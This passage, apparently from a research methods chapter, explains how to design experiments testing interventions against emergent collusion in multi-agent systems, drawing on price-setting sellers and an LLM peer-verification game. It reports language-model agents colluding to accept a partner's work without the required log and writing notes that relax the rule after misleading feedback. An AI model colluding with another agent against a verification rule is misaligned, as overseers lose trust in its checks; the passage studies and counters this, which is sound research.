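Luo and colleagues' trained model colluded in 1% of episodes when the logs were too long to send. The untrained model colluded in 65% of episodes on the same ten task sequences, with the same prompts, memory and feedback. This comparison is needed because some language models might rarely collude in this game even without the training, so the 1% alone doesn't show that the training worked. The 93.6% figure from Shi, Zhang and Yang could not have replaced the untrained model's result, because it is a share of whole games rather than episodes and comes from other models.

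The untreated arm should differ from the treated arm only in the intervention, but an intervention often requires a second change. In *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, Sharma (2025) added a universal basic income to a simulated economy of learning households and a learning government. The simulator ended an episode when consumption and government spending together exceeded output. Basic income triggered this rule so often that Sharma replaced it with a penalty. Giving the new rule only to the treated arm would have mixed the effect of the income with the effect of longer episodes. Sharma describes the basic income as the only difference between the two economies, which implies that both used the penalty.

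### Sellers who keep or change their rivals

Arslan and colleagues ran an unusually complete set of comparisons in the price game. They changed who competes with whom, which a marketplace controls and the sellers' owners don't. Four sellers trade in sixteen simulated markets with two seats each. In one arm, every seller keeps the same rival for all 8,000 rounds. In the other, the program re-pairs the sellers at random after each episode, which lasts 50 rounds on average. Each seller combines a Q-learning table, which in effect sets the price, with a small language model.

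If re-pairing is the intervention, the sellers who keep their rivals are the untreated group. The collusion index, averaged over training, was 0.27 lower with re-pairing than without it (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.35), and it was lower in all 20 pairs of runs.

The starting point matters for interpreting such a difference. The sellers begin with an index of 0.39, close to the 0.38 that random prices give. With the rival's price hidden, the index averaged 0.53 for sellers who kept their rival (the untreated arm) and 0.23 for those who changed (the treated arm). The gap of 0.30 therefore combines a rise of 0.14 in the untreated arm with a fall of 0.16 in the treated one. Comparing the treated sellers only with their own starting point would show the fall, but not that prices would otherwise have risen.

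In another variant, Arslan and colleagues gave the language model more influence over the price. The untreated sellers then averaged 0.35, slightly below their starting point, and the re-paired sellers averaged 0.19. Re-pairing still lowered prices, but it did not prevent a rise, because prices no longer rose without it.

### Does the behaviour appear when it should?

A positive control is a setup in which the behaviour does appear, tested in the same way as the treated system. Arslan and colleagues needed one because their first sellers never colluded. These sellers used the language model without the table and learned by policy gradient, which makes an action more likely when the rewards that follow it are better than expected.

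Arslan and colleagues counted a pair of sellers as collusive at a checkpoint if it met three conditions. The index had to exceed 0.6, and the sellers' individual indices had to differ by less than 0.3. After a forced price cut, the rival had to lower its own price and then undo at least half of that reduction within 25 rounds, on at least half of the test's starts. The policy-gradient sellers met these conditions in 0 of 48 tests. In a simplified version without the language model, policy gradient failed in all 265 tests, even when the learner received the relevant information about past prices directly.

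Suppose a researcher had tried an intervention on this learner. The treated sellers would not have colluded, so the intervention would have seemed to work. An untreated arm would have exposed the mistake, since its sellers would not have colluded either, but the researcher still would not have known why. Collusion might be impossible in that market, the test might be unable to detect it, or the learner might be unable to find it. Arslan and colleagues could rule out the first two explanations because a Q-learner in the same market passed the same test. They limit their conclusion to the training budget and settings they tried.

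In the main experiment, sellers with the Q-table met the conditions in about a fifth of tests under the same market conditions. At that rate, we would expect them to be met in about ten of the 48 tests, but they were met in none. The comparison is rough because the 48 tests came from only six training runs, each half as long as those in the main experiment.

Policy gradient could sustain collusion that the researchers had installed by hand. It did so in all 80 tests when the policy almost always took its preferred action, but for none of five seeds when the policy was more random. Installed collusion is useful for checking a detector, but testing whether an intervention stops collusion from *arising* requires a learner that starts colluding on its own.

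The behaviour can also be so strong that nothing seems to affect it. Arslan and colleagues prompted the language model Mistral-7B to set prices without showing it the rival's price. Its index was 0.97 with a constant rival and 0.98 when it was re-paired with different rivals. They didn't check whether the model responds to its surroundings under this prompt. If it sets a high price whatever its input, we can learn little about re-pairing from this result.

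They did run this check on a different model, Qwen2.5-14B, in a version where it could see the rival's price. When the rival always charged the competitive price, the model also priced close to that level in all four runs. Its high prices against other sellers therefore depended on what those sellers did.

### Does the effect disappear when it should?

A negative control keeps everything about the intervention except the part that is supposed to work. Re-pairing changes each seller's rival, but it also ends episodes in all markets at once and moves sellers into seats with a different price history. A population of only two sellers can serve as the negative control, because re-pairing still has these other effects but each seller meets the same rival again.

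Arslan and colleagues ran this version with sellers that used only a Q-table. In 25 sets of runs, the arms differed by −0.025 (interval −0.065 to 0.015). With four sellers, the difference was 0.306. The changes in timing and price history therefore don't explain the effect.

The test for punishment needs a negative control too. After a forced price cut, the rival's price may fall because it was about to fall anyway. Arslan and colleagues therefore continued each game twice from the same state, once with the forced cut and once without, and measured the difference in the rival's price. The control mattered because prices cycled or drifted without a forced cut on at least one start at more than 60% of the tested checkpoints.

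A seller that always chooses the most profitable price against its rival's last price will cut its own price when the rival does, even with no intention of punishing the rival. Arslan and colleagues calculated this ordinary response and subtracted it. It accounted for 48% of the apparent punishment in the condition where the apparent punishment was largest, and in another condition the remainder was negative. The subtraction removes too much in some cases, because the sellers distinguish only four broad price ranges, and on 43% of starts the cut stayed within one range, so the other seller could not detect it. On the starts where the other seller could detect the cut, the ordinary response accounted for 40%.

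A negative control can also weaken an explanation for an effect. Arslan and colleagues suspected that sellers that meet repeatedly push up each other's value estimates, which should make their Q-tables more alike. With hidden prices, the Q-tables of regular rivals had a correlation of 0.036, compared with 0.017 for sellers that had never met, so meeting did not explain about half of the similarity.

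### Finished agents and retrained agents

An intervention can be applied after agents have finished learning, or it can be in place while they learn. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) calls the first kind post-policy and the second pre-policy. Agents can adapt to the change only if the intervention is pre-policy.

Half of the workers are hard-working and half are lazy. A job offer is worth 5 to a worker, and university costs a hard-working one 1 and a lazy one 2. The hiring system's only input is whether an applicant has a degree. The firm gains 3 if it hires a hard-working applicant, loses 2 if it hires a lazy one, and loses 1 if it rejects a hard-working one. In one equilibrium (a set of policies where nobody gains by changing only their own), no worker goes to university and the system hires everyone without a degree. The system might reject graduates,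 since the firm loses nothing by this as long as there are none.

Now a lottery sends half of the workers to university. If the finished hiring system stays in place and rejects graduates, the average worker gets

½ · 5 + ½ · (−1.5) = 1.75.

If the firm recalculates its policy with the lottery in mind, a degree no longer says anything about how hard someone works. Hiring everyone is then the better choice, and the average worker gets

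½ · 5 + ½ · (5 − 1.5) = 4.25.

Hammond and colleagues report the figure of 4.25, and 1.75 follows from the same payoffs. The same lottery leaves workers much better off when the hiring system can adapt to it. In other games, adaptation could instead cancel a benefit.

In a market with several vendors, perhaps only some of the agents will adapt. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) extends the theory to this case. In its version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two prisoners who both defect get two years each. If only one cooperates, that prisoner gets five years and the other goes free. The designer changes the rules so that both go free if both cooperate, but tells only Alice. Cooperating and defecting are now equally plausible policies for her. If she picks one at random while Bob still defects, the reward for cooperation raises their expected total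 prison time from 4 years to 4.5, because only Alice knows about it.

Both papers assume that agents settle on an equilibrium or some other specified form of rational play. Learning agents may not, so the only way to find out how they adapt is to retrain them. Arslan and colleagues' data show how much retraining can matter. In one test they gave already trained sellers a new rival, and in another they trained sellers under re-pairing. The table shows how far the collusion index fell by the end of training in each case, compared with sellers who kept their rival.

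| | Rival's price visible | Rival's price hidden |
|---|---|---|
| New rival for finished sellers | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| Re-pairing throughout training | 0.15 | 0.52 |

Swapping the rivals of finished sellers suggests that changing rivals helps when prices are visible and does almost nothing when they are hidden. Re-pairing sellers during training suggests the opposite, although the interval for the 0.15 is wide, from −0.13 to 0.46. A finished seller that cannot see its rival's price cannot react to a new one, so the swap does little, whereas re-pairing during training changes what the seller learns. The two interventions aren't identical, since a swap happens only once, but a researcher short of computing time could easily use the swap as a stand-in for re-pairing.

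Retraining also has to last long enough. Arslan and colleagues extended training to a million rounds, with the Q-table alone setting prices. With visible prices, the difference between the arms was then only 0.08, because the re-paired sellers had also learned to charge high prices. With hidden prices, it was still 0.59. For a marketplace whose sellers never stop learning, these figures matter more than those after 8,000 rounds.

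Tests on finished agents are appropriate when the agents won't learn after deployment, as with the warehouse robots that Altmann and colleagues had in mind. The distinction between finished and learning agents is less clear for language-model agents that keep notes, because they have more time to adapt to an intervention in the first episode than to one in the eighth.

### Using the same seeds in both arms

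When each arm needs its own training, the researcher can also pair the arms by seed, as in the coin test. This means training both arms on the same seeds and analysing the differences within pairs. Pairing helps more when a seed affects both arms similarly.

Let *Y*₁ be the result of a treated run and *Y*₀ the result of the untreated run on the same seed. Across seeds, the results have standard deviations *s*₁ and *s*₀ and correlation *r*. The variance of a single difference is

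Var(*Y*₁ − *Y*₀) = *s*₁² + *s*₀² − 2·*r*·*s*₁·*s*₀.

The estimated effect is the average difference over *n* independent seeds, so its variance is

(*s*₁² + *s*₀² − 2·*r*·*s*₁·*s*₀) / *n*.

With separate seeds for the two arms, the results are uncorrelated and the variance is (*s*₁² + *s*₀²)/*n*. If both spreads equal *s*, pairing reduces the variance from 2*s*²/*n* to 2*s*²(1 − *r*)/*n*. The width of a confidence interval is proportional to the square root of the variance, so pairing makes the interval narrower by a factor of

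1 / √(1 − *r*).

For *r* = 0.9 this is √10, or about 3.2, so a researcher using separate seeds would need ten times as many runs for the same precision.

Sharma measured the gain in the simulated economy, which has 100 households and a government that learns to set taxes. Sharma trained the government with and without the basic income on the same 22 seeds for each of three objectives. Results with and without the basic income correlated across seeds at 0.68 to 0.99, depending on the objective and on whether the outcome was economic output or wealth inequality.

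When the government pursued both output and equality, basic income changed the Gini coefficient of wealth by −0.039. This coefficient is 0 when all households own the same amount and approaches 1 when one household owns everything. The paired 95% interval was [−0.052, −0.027]. Treating the same 44 runs as unrelated gave [−0.097, 0.018], which includes zero. The paired interval is 4.6 times narrower, close to the factor of 5.2 that the formula gives for the measured correlation of 0.963, assuming equal spreads.

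A paired comparison can still be inconclusive. When the government pursued only output, the correlation for wealth inequality was 0.68, yet even the paired interval, [−0.054, 0.006], included zero.

Sharma's evidence comes from one simulator and one type of intervention. Pairing does not narrow the interval when the correlation is zero, and it widens the interval when the correlation is negative. With very few seeds, pairing also has a small drawback that Sharma's variance formula leaves out. A standard interval from five uncorrelated pairs is about 20% wider than one from two independent groups of five, because the paired analysis estimates the spread from only five differences.

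Pairing treated and untreated runs by seed may well help less in testing interventions against unwanted behaviour than it did for basic income. Sharma suggests that the seed determines which of a few tax regimes the government learns, and that basic income makes only small adjustments within that regime. An intervention against collusion is meant to move the agents out of the regime they would otherwise settle in. If it succeeds, the untreated result may no longer predict the treated one.

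A successful intervention can also leave little variation in the treated arm, which limits the gain from pairing even if the correlation stays high. Suppose the collusion index has a standard deviation of 0.20 without the intervention and 0.02 with it. At *r* = 0.9, the paired interval is only about 1.1 times narrower than the unpaired one. Planning an experiment around a 3.2-fold narrowing would be unwise without first measuring the correlation in a few trial runs.

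The comparison also depends on which random choices the arms share. If re-pairing draws from the same random number generator as exploration, exploration in the two arms soon becomes unrelated, even when they start from the same seed. Using separate generators for initial weights, exploration and the environment reduces this problem. Within one run, each agent still needs its own seed, to avoid the synchronicity that Douglas and colleagues describe.

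The runs that Arslan and colleagues compared had less in common than Sharma's. The eight runs in each of their five blocks began with identical parameters, but a random draw decided which run got which seed for exploration and re-pairing. Because of this random assignment, if re-pairing had no effect in any pair of runs, each of the 20 differences was equally likely to have had the opposite sign. Arslan and colleagues calculated their test statistic for all 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations of signs, and only 0.034% gave a value at least as large as the observed one.

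One can also start both arms from the same saved history instead of the same seed, which is cheaper for language-model agents.

### Which part of the intervention does the work?

An ablation removes one part of a system or an intervention and leaves the rest in place. For example, Luo and colleagues tested a variant without a reward for the agents' own work, and it solved fewer tasks. This showed what that reward contributed, which comparing the full method with the untrained model could not have done.

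Re-pairing also makes several changes at once, including giving each seller more rivals and making each encounter shorter. Arslan and colleagues separated these two changes by accident when a programming error gave every seller about three permanent rivals, spread over its different markets. Compared with full re-pairing, the index was 0.05 higher with three permanent rivals and 0.23 higher with one. The number of rivals therefore seems to matter more than the length of the encounters. The interval for the 0.05 difference runs from −0.07 to 0.17, so three permanent rivals may still differ somewhat from full re-pairing.

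When a prompted language model is re-paired, it reads a history that mixes rounds against several rivals, which might confuse it enough to lower its prices. With the rival's price hidden, Qwen2.5-7B had an index of 0.48 with a constant rival and 0.04 with re-pairing in every round. When the prompt listed only rounds against the current rival, the re-paired agents' index was 0.25. About half of the effect therefore came from the history in the prompt, either because it mixed rivals or because it was more recent than the filtered history. A seller's owner could presumably undo that half by filtering the history, without the marketplace noticing.

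The result of an ablation can depend on which outcome is measured. When Arslan and colleagues disabled the language model's influence on the price, the effect of re-pairing hardly changed (0.204 instead of 0.206), but a new rival for finished sellers lowered the index by only 0.16 instead of 0.29. With five blocks, this could be chance, but it is a reason to repeat an ablation on every outcome in the main claim.

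### Fair tuning and fresh seeds

Sharma trained both arms with the same algorithm, settings and training time. This is a sensible default, but identical settings can favour one arm. A fine for high prices makes rewards larger and more variable, so a learning rate that works well without the fine may work badly with it. Unequal tuning is probably a more common problem, because researchers spend weeks adjusting their own intervention and then compare it with an untreated system at its default settings. For a fair comparison, both arms should get the same number of trial configurations, the same training time per configuration and the same rule for choosing among them.

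Realistic settings for the untreated arm are the ones an owner would choose, usually those with the highest reward. Choosing the settings that produce the most unwanted behaviour would exaggerate the benefit of the intervention. In the price game, both criteria lead to largely the same settings, because a firm that tunes its pricing program for profit will tend to select settings that collude.

The final test should use different seeds from those used for tuning. Suppose a researcher tries ten versions of an intervention, none of which has any effect, and measures each on the collusion index with independent errors and a standard error of 0.05. The best of the ten will on average seem to lower the index by 0.077, because the expected maximum of ten standard normal draws is about 1.54. This apparent improvement will remain if the researcher tests that version again on the same seeds, but will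 vanish on new ones. Tuning both arms equally doesn't solve this problem, because the results for both can still be too good.

Arslan and colleagues repeatedly adjusted their experiments with prompted models after seeing earlier results, so they retested some findings on fresh seeds. When the prompt showed the rival's price, the 7B model's index was 0.22 lower with re-pairing in the first ten sets of runs (interval 0.02 to 0.42), but the difference was 0.01 in ten new sets. With the rival's price hidden, the difference was 0.38 at first and 0.44 on fresh seeds. Only the second finding was replicated, although both initial intervals excluded zero.

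## Does the effect hold in environments not used in training?

Retesting on new seeds shows whether a result was luck, but the agents still play the same game. An intervention can pass this test and still fail when the position of a wall or the demand for a product changes. To test for such failures, a researcher needs a set of games that differ in known ways and must decide in advance which ones the agents may train on.

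### A family of games

Eschenbaum and colleagues treat such a collection as a family of Markov games, one for each value of the context *k*, the settings that stay fixed within a game. For the two-room grid, *k* could be the size of the rooms, the row of the passage and the agents' starting cells. For the price game, it could be production costs and product quality.

Let *U*₀(*k*) be the rate of the unwanted behaviour in context *k* without the intervention, and *U*₁(*k*) the rate with it. The effect in that context is

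*E*(*k*) = *U*₀(*k*) − *U*₁(*k*).

An intervention works in new environments if *E*(*k*) is large, at least on average, for contexts outside the training set.

The claim that an effect holds in new environments can be about agents that have finished training or agents that learn in the new environment. Most published tests are of the first kind. Luo and colleagues, for example, put their trained model into new games without training it further. Testing whether re-pairing learning sellers works in a new market takes far more computation, because sellers must be trained there from scratch both with and without re-pairing. Success in one new market is also only weak evidence that re-pairing will work in another.

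A common summary is the generalisation gap, which is the average return in the training contexts minus the average return in the test contexts. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, recommend it only as a supplement to test performance, because an agent that acts at random has a gap of about zero. Their survey covers single agents, but the same objection applies to interventions, since one that has no effect in either set of contexts also has no gap. The gap can also wrongly suggest that an intervention fails to generalise. Suppose agents block each other in 80% of training games and 20% of test games, and the intervention lowers these rates to 8% and 2%. The effect shrinks from 72 percentage points to 18, although the intervention removes nine tenths of the blocking in both sets. Reporting *U*₀ and *U*₁ separately for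 each set avoids this confusion.

### Three ways for an environment to be new

Suppose a program generates floor plans with two rooms, each 5 to 9 cells wide, and a passage in a random row. The agents train on some of these plans.

The mildest test uses new floor plans from the same program. Because these are a random sample, they can be used to estimate how often the treated agents would block each other across all the plans the program can produce. If the agents block each other on none of 100 new plans, the true share of plans on which they would block is below about 3%, with 95% confidence. With only 10 plans, the upper bound is 26%. These bounds don't cover plans the program can't produce, such as one with a room 20 cells wide.

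Testing on rooms wider than those used in training is extrapolation. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) classes a test as interpolation if all its values lie within the limits of the training values, and as extrapolation if they all lie outside. A test can also extrapolate in one dimension and interpolate in another, for example with wider rooms but familiar passage rows. Changing one dimension at a time is more informative than changing everything at once, because it shows which change breaks the intervention. Testing widths of 10, 12, 15 and 20 would show whether the effect fades gradually or collapses, but would not give a failure rate for "larger buildings", because those widths were not sampled from a population of buildings.

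A change of structure, such as adding a second passage or a third agent, is one the program cannot produce at any setting. Each such change is a case study, in which a failure refutes the claim that the intervention works in general, while a success mainly supports an explanation of why it works. For example, if an intervention is supposed to work by making agents give way, it should still work when a second passage is added, whereas one that works because the agents happened to find a detour probably won't.

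Researchers often test agents in hand-designed environments. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, trained agents for two-player contests on generated levels and tested them on human-designed levels of a tag game and on Formula 1 racetracks. Hand-designed environments resemble real use more than random levels do, but there are usually few of them, and they reflect their designers' ideas about what makes a level interesting.

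### Building a random test set

The first step is to build a level generator and publish the range of every parameter. Traffic Navigation, a game in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (McKee, Leibo and colleagues, 2022), is a good example to follow. Eight players cross a grid to reach their goals, gaining 1 point for each goal and losing 1 for each collision. The generator picks a width and a height between 10 and 20 cells, opens gaps in the outer wall for starting cells and goals, and scatters wall blocks over the interior. McKee and colleagues also generated 100,000 levels and plotted how open they were and how many walls they had. This is worth copying because the ranges alone don't show what a typical level looks like.

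If a seed fixes the whole level, researchers can't widen the passage and leave the rest alone. Kirk and colleagues therefore advise against purely random generation and recommend combining it with factors the researcher can control. For the two-room grid, the program could take the passage width as an input and choose everything else at random.

Next, a program has to check that each environment has a solution. If agents cannot avoid blocking on a floor plan, both arms fail there and the intervention looks weaker than it is. Traffic Navigation's generator checks that every goal is reachable from every starting cell, which only guarantees that each agent could reach its goal alone. A layout with two agents facing each other in a narrow dead-end corridor would pass this check even if each needed to reach the other's end. Two agents on 100 free cells have only 9,900 joint positions, so a program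 can search them all for a joint solution. Eight agents have more than seven quadrillion, so a check that needs less computation may have to do.

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues report that the Overcooked Generalisation Challenge (Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of generated kitchens for two cooks, does not exclude kitchens where the task cannot be completed. They also report that agents did poorly on it with new partners. A low score on such a benchmark is hard to interpret, because impossible kitchens may account for part of it.

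The third step is to run untreated agents in every environment and record how often the unwanted behaviour occurs, because it may not occur at all. Eschenbaum and colleagues let Q-learning sellers learn to collude, then moved them to markets with other parameters or rivals. Collusion consistently broke down, and the sellers played close to the competitive equilibrium. An intervention tested there would have had no collusion to suppress, as with the policy-gradient sellers. The sellers did return to collusion if they kept learning, but this took many periods, so a short test would have missed it.

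Dropping the environments where the behaviour doesn't occur introduces an error if the same untreated games are used both to select environments and to measure the intervention's effect. Suppose agents block each other by chance in half of all games on every floor plan, and the intervention does nothing. The researcher runs one untreated game on each plan and keeps the plans where blocking occurred. The untreated rate in those games is 100% by construction, while the treated agents block in 50% of theirs, so the intervention appears to have halved blocking. Running new untreated games on the selected plans removes the error.

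The researcher should then freeze the test set, ideally before designing the intervention. The constants in the reward formula for the two-room grid fit one floor plan, and a designer who can see 100 test floor plans can tune constants to those too. The researcher should draw a separate set of environments for development. If the agents train on generated environments, the training program must also skip any that are in the test set, including rotated or mirrored copies.

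Finally, the results should cover both the full set and the environments where the behaviour occurred. Here is an invented example with 100 floor plans and agents that always behave the same way on the same plan:

| Floor plans | Blocking without the intervention | Blocking with it |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking occurred untreated (60) | 60 | 6 |
| No blocking untreated (40) | 0 | 4 |
| All (100) | 60 | 10 |

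The intervention removes 90% of the blocking (top row), but it causes blocking on a tenth of the plans that previously had none (middle row). A researcher who discarded the plans that had no blocking would miss this. The bottom row gives the result that the owner of a similar building should expect before knowing which of the two kinds it is.

### How many environments must the agents train on?

McKee and colleagues published the classic measurement of how badly agents can do outside their training levels, though they tested no intervention. Besides Traffic Navigation, they used the kitchen game Overcooked, a team version of Capture the Flag, and HarvestPatch, in which six players collect apples. Apples regrow only while others remain in the same patch, so greedy players can permanently strip a patch, which is a typical case of unwanted emergent behaviour.

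For each game, they trained agents on sets of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 generated levels, with ten training runs per set size (nine for Capture the Flag). All players in a game were copies of one policy. They then tested every policy on its training levels and on 100 held-out levels. The table shows the average reward on training levels / held-out levels.

| Levels in training | HarvestPatch | Traffic Navigation | Overcooked | Capture the Flag |
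|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152.4 / 96.9 | 65.5 / 6.3 | 359.7 / 0.4 | 213.6 / 3.0 |
| 10 | 115.1 / 101.0 | 58.7 / 28.4 | 345.5 / 2.8 | 222.1 / 45.0 |
| 100 | 113.5 / 110.0 | 59.8 / 51.4 | 351.8 / 103.0 | 174.4 / 128.8 |
| 1,000 | 114.1 / 109.8 | 58.7 / 58.5 | 296.6 / 244.6 | 159.0 / 147.7 |
| 10,000 | 114.6 / 112.5 | 59.0 / 58.9 | 284.4 / 274.0 | 161.7 / 150.5 |

Agents have to be competent in the test environments before anyone can test whether they behave well there. In Overcooked, agents trained in one kitchen delivered almost no soup in a new one, and training in ten kitchens barely helped. This would not be a meaningful test of an intervention meant to stop agents getting in each other's way. Agents that don't know how to make soup in a new kitchen may get in each other's way more or less than competent ones, but with or without the intervention, this would not be the behaviour it targets.

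The number of training levels needed depends on the game. With 1,000 levels, the gap had closed in Traffic Navigation but was still 52 points in Overcooked. HarvestPatch agents did fairly well on new levels even after training on one. Their gap of 55.5 points with one training level is unreliable because the standard deviation between runs was 62.3, probably because some levels have more apples than others.

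In Overcooked, training on more varied levels reduced the reward on the training levels from 359.7 to 284.4. If a researcher compares a system trained with the intervention on many levels to an untreated system trained on one, the result will mix this loss with the effect of the intervention, so both systems need to be trained on the same levels.

Rewards alone don't show what the agents did. In a study of collisions, for example, a reward of 6.3 in Traffic Navigation could mean that the players rarely reached their goals and rarely collided, or that they reached many goals and collided almost as often.

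McKee and colleagues also varied the players by training populations of one to eight policies, and up to sixteen for Capture the Flag, on a single level. To check that larger populations were more varied, they measured roughly how often two members would choose different actions in the same situation. In Overcooked, this rose from 0 for one policy to 0.54 for eight, and reward in the training kitchen rose from 199.5 to 302.9. Larger populations were also stronger at Capture the Flag. In HarvestPatch and Traffic Navigation, population size made no significant difference to reward. These tests used the training level, so they don't show whether varied partners help in a new environment.

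### Generated kitchens since then

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, compared training in varied environments with training alongside varied partners. Their generator takes the walls of one of five standard Overcooked kitchens, places the pots, ingredients and counters at random where the cooks can reach them, and rotates the result. It can produce up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens. They trained one kind of agent across these kitchens, always with a copy of itself. They trained the other kinds in a single standard kitchen, with varied or partly random partners. Each agent trained for 3 billion steps, and there were six seeds for each kind.

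The two methods that trained agents with varied or random partners scored zero in all 100 held-out generated kitchens. Agents trained across many kitchens scored much higher, even though they were always tested with an unfamiliar partner. Training with many partners evidently did not prepare agents for new kitchens.

The same agents also did well in the five standard kitchens, which Jha and colleagues had kept out of training. These kitchens had the same walls as the training kitchens and differed only in the arrangement of the equipment, so this part of the test is milder than it sounds. Whether a held-out environment is a new sample from the training generator or a change of structure depends on what that generator can produce.

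Jha and colleagues then trained copies of the general agent for another 100 million steps, each in one standard kitchen. The copies improved in those kitchens but got worse on the 100 generated ones. Adapting an intervention to a particular site could likewise lose its wider effect, so the test in new environments has to come after the last round of tuning.

*Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) uses 6,000 generated kitchens of 7 × 5 cells and tests on five unseen ones chosen because they make coordination hard. This is a stress test, so their average doesn't estimate the average over ordinary kitchens. The reported means come from 100 runs but only three random seeds.

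A program can also search for difficult cases. Samvelyan did this for a finished football-playing policy. The program divided the pitch into 160 cells, changed the positions of the ball and the players step by step, and kept the situations in which the policy did worst compared with other policies. This search finds weaknesses that 100 random situations would probably miss, but it doesn't measure how common they are, because the program looked for them on purpose. For an intervention, it is sensible to estimate the failure rate on a random set of situations and search for failures separately.

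### PROVE on new task sequences

The most complete recent test of an intervention in new environments comes from the peer-verification game. Luo and colleagues trained on 40 task sequences and kept another 10 for testing. Each sequence fixes the tasks that two agents receive in successive episodes. The tasks come from three families: code analysis, record extraction and data search.

The model is Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight language model. Training adjusts only a small set of added weights, called an adapter. The agents played 192 games of six episodes each, 16 games for each of the 12 updates. Some games had a message limit that made it impossible to send the log. Six episodes are enough for collusion to appear, since the untrained model first colluded between the second and the sixth.

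The reward for a verdict depends on whether the log arrived. Only a few of the hundreds of model calls in a game are verdicts, so Luo and colleagues give each call the reward of the outcome it influences. A message gets the average reward of the two verdicts in that episode, and a private note gets the reward of the agent's next verdict. A call made while solving the agent's own task gets +1 if the answer is correct and −1 if it isn't.

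The 16 games form four groups, and the four games in a group use the same task sequence. The algorithm compares each call with the corresponding calls in its group. If *r* is the reward of a call, and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation in the group, its advantage is

*A* = (*r* − *μ*) / *σ*.

Suppose no log has arrived in episode 4, and the same agent rejects in three games and accepts in one. The rewards are 0, 0, 0 and −1, so *μ* = −0.25 and *σ* = 0.43. Each rejection has an advantage of 0.58 and the acceptance −1.73, so the update makes accepting without the log less likely. If each game were scored as a whole instead, an unsupported acceptance in a game that otherwise went better than the rest would have a positive advantage and become more likely.

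In the test, both agents used the same model and played one ten-episode game per sequence, with the log too long to send. Collusion fell from 65.0% to 1.0% of episodes, a difference of −64.0 points (95% interval [−69.0, −58.0]). Task success fell by 0.5 points, because the untrained model solved 26 of the 400 tasks that the trained model did not, while the trained model solved 24 that the untrained model did not.

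Luo and colleagues fixed the number of updates in advance and reported results for the final model, so they did not pick the best of several versions. During training, collusion fell to 47.0% after four updates, 11.0% after six and 7.0% after ten. They also scored the published games of ten other models on the same sequences, and those models colluded in 14.0% to 85.0% of episodes.

The trained agents received misleading feedback 164 times, each time reading that a rejection had been wrong. The untrained agents, who rejected less, received it 50 times. After such feedback, the untrained agents wrote a note that relaxed the rule in 78% of cases, and the trained agents did so in 32%. After writing such a note, untrained agents accepted without the log in the next episode 72% of the time, compared with 9% for trained agents. The figures about notes depend on the keyword search discussed earlier.

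### Longer games, a new wording and other message limits

The ten sequences are probably best described as fresh draws, because they contain the same three families of tasks as the training sequences. The length of the games, however, is an extrapolation, from six episodes in training to ten. In episodes seven to ten, the untrained model colluded in 39 of 40 episodes and the trained model in one. The temptation to collude accumulates over a game, so the longer games would have exposed an intervention that only delayed collusion by a few episodes.

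Luo and colleagues then changed the setting without further training. In one test they paraphrased the verdict rule, and in two others they changed the message limit from 200 characters to 100 in one and 400 in the other. These games lasted six episodes. Collusion rates are percentages of episodes, and differences are in percentage points with 95% intervals.

| Setting | Untrained | Trained | Difference in collusion | Difference in task success |
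|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded rule | 51.7 | 0.0 | −51.7 [−60.0, −43.3] | −0.8 [−3.7, +2.5] |
| 100 characters | 40.0 | 0.0 | −40.0 [−48.3, −31.7] | −1.2 [−4.2, +1.3] |
| 400 characters | 51.7 | 1.7 | −50.0 [−58.3, −40.0] | −0.4 [−5.4, +4.2] |

The untrained model colluded in every setting, at about the same rate as under the original conditions (43.3% in six episodes). There was therefore collusion for the intervention to suppress, unlike in the markets where it disappeared on its own.

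All three collusion figures come from games where the right verdict is to reject, because five messages can't hold a typical log even with a 400-character limit. The figures therefore can't show whether the trained model would still accept work under the new wording once the log has arrived. A 1,000-character limit would be a harder test, because five messages could then hold some logs but not others, so the right verdict would change within a game.

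### How far the PROVE result reaches

The interval of [−69.0, −58.0] looks reassuringly narrow. It comes from ten test sequences, on which training removed 7, 6, 7, 5, 7, 7, 6, 8, 5 and 6 collusive episodes out of ten. Luo and colleagues computed the interval with a bootstrap. They drew ten sequences from these ten with replacement, averaged their differences and repeated this 4,000 times. The middle 95% of the averages form the interval.

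It therefore describes what might happen with other task sequences of the same kind and the same trained model, but not what might happen if the model were trained again. The results all appear to come from one training run of the full method. The variant without a reward for the agents' own tasks had to be trained separately, and it also colluded less than the untrained model. That makes a fluke less likely, but it doesn't show how much the size of the effect would vary between runs.

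Ten test games are also a small sample for judging rare failures. One of the ten contained a collusive episode, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 0.3% to 45% for the share of such games with any collusion. The average rate of collusion per episode is much better established than the chance that a given game has none.

The ten sequences may also have influenced the design. Luo and colleagues used them to test the final version, the intermediate versions and the variant. If they kept the reward for the agents' own tasks because of the comparison with the variant, the sequences were no longer fully held out for the final test. An effect of 64 points would hardly disappear for that reason, but the estimate for task success is small enough to be sensitive to it.

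The largest gap is that every test uses the same environment, with one kind of rule, and Luo and colleagues say that the adapter enforces that environment's rule. They suggest other rules of the same form, such as approving code only after its tests have passed. A model that had learned to insist on evidence in general would follow such a rule without further training, but one that had learned to look for a complete log might approve the code as soon as its partner asked.

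## Does the effect hold with partners not met in training?

In the PROVE results so far, both agents had gone through the training. In real use, a trained reviewer may check the work of another vendor's agent, which nobody trained against collusion. An intervention that works on every floor plan and under every message limit can still fail with such a partner. New partners can also make the unwanted behaviour disappear without an intervention, which can mislead an evaluator just as badly.

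### Why agents depend on their training partners

Suppose pairs of robots learn to pass each other in a corridor two cells wide. Keeping left works as well as keeping right, and each pair settles on one rule by chance. Every robot gets past its training partner without trouble. But when two robots from different pairs meet, half of the pairings combine different rules, and those robots meet head-on. With *k* equally likely rules, robots from different pairs follow the same rule in 1/*k* of cases.

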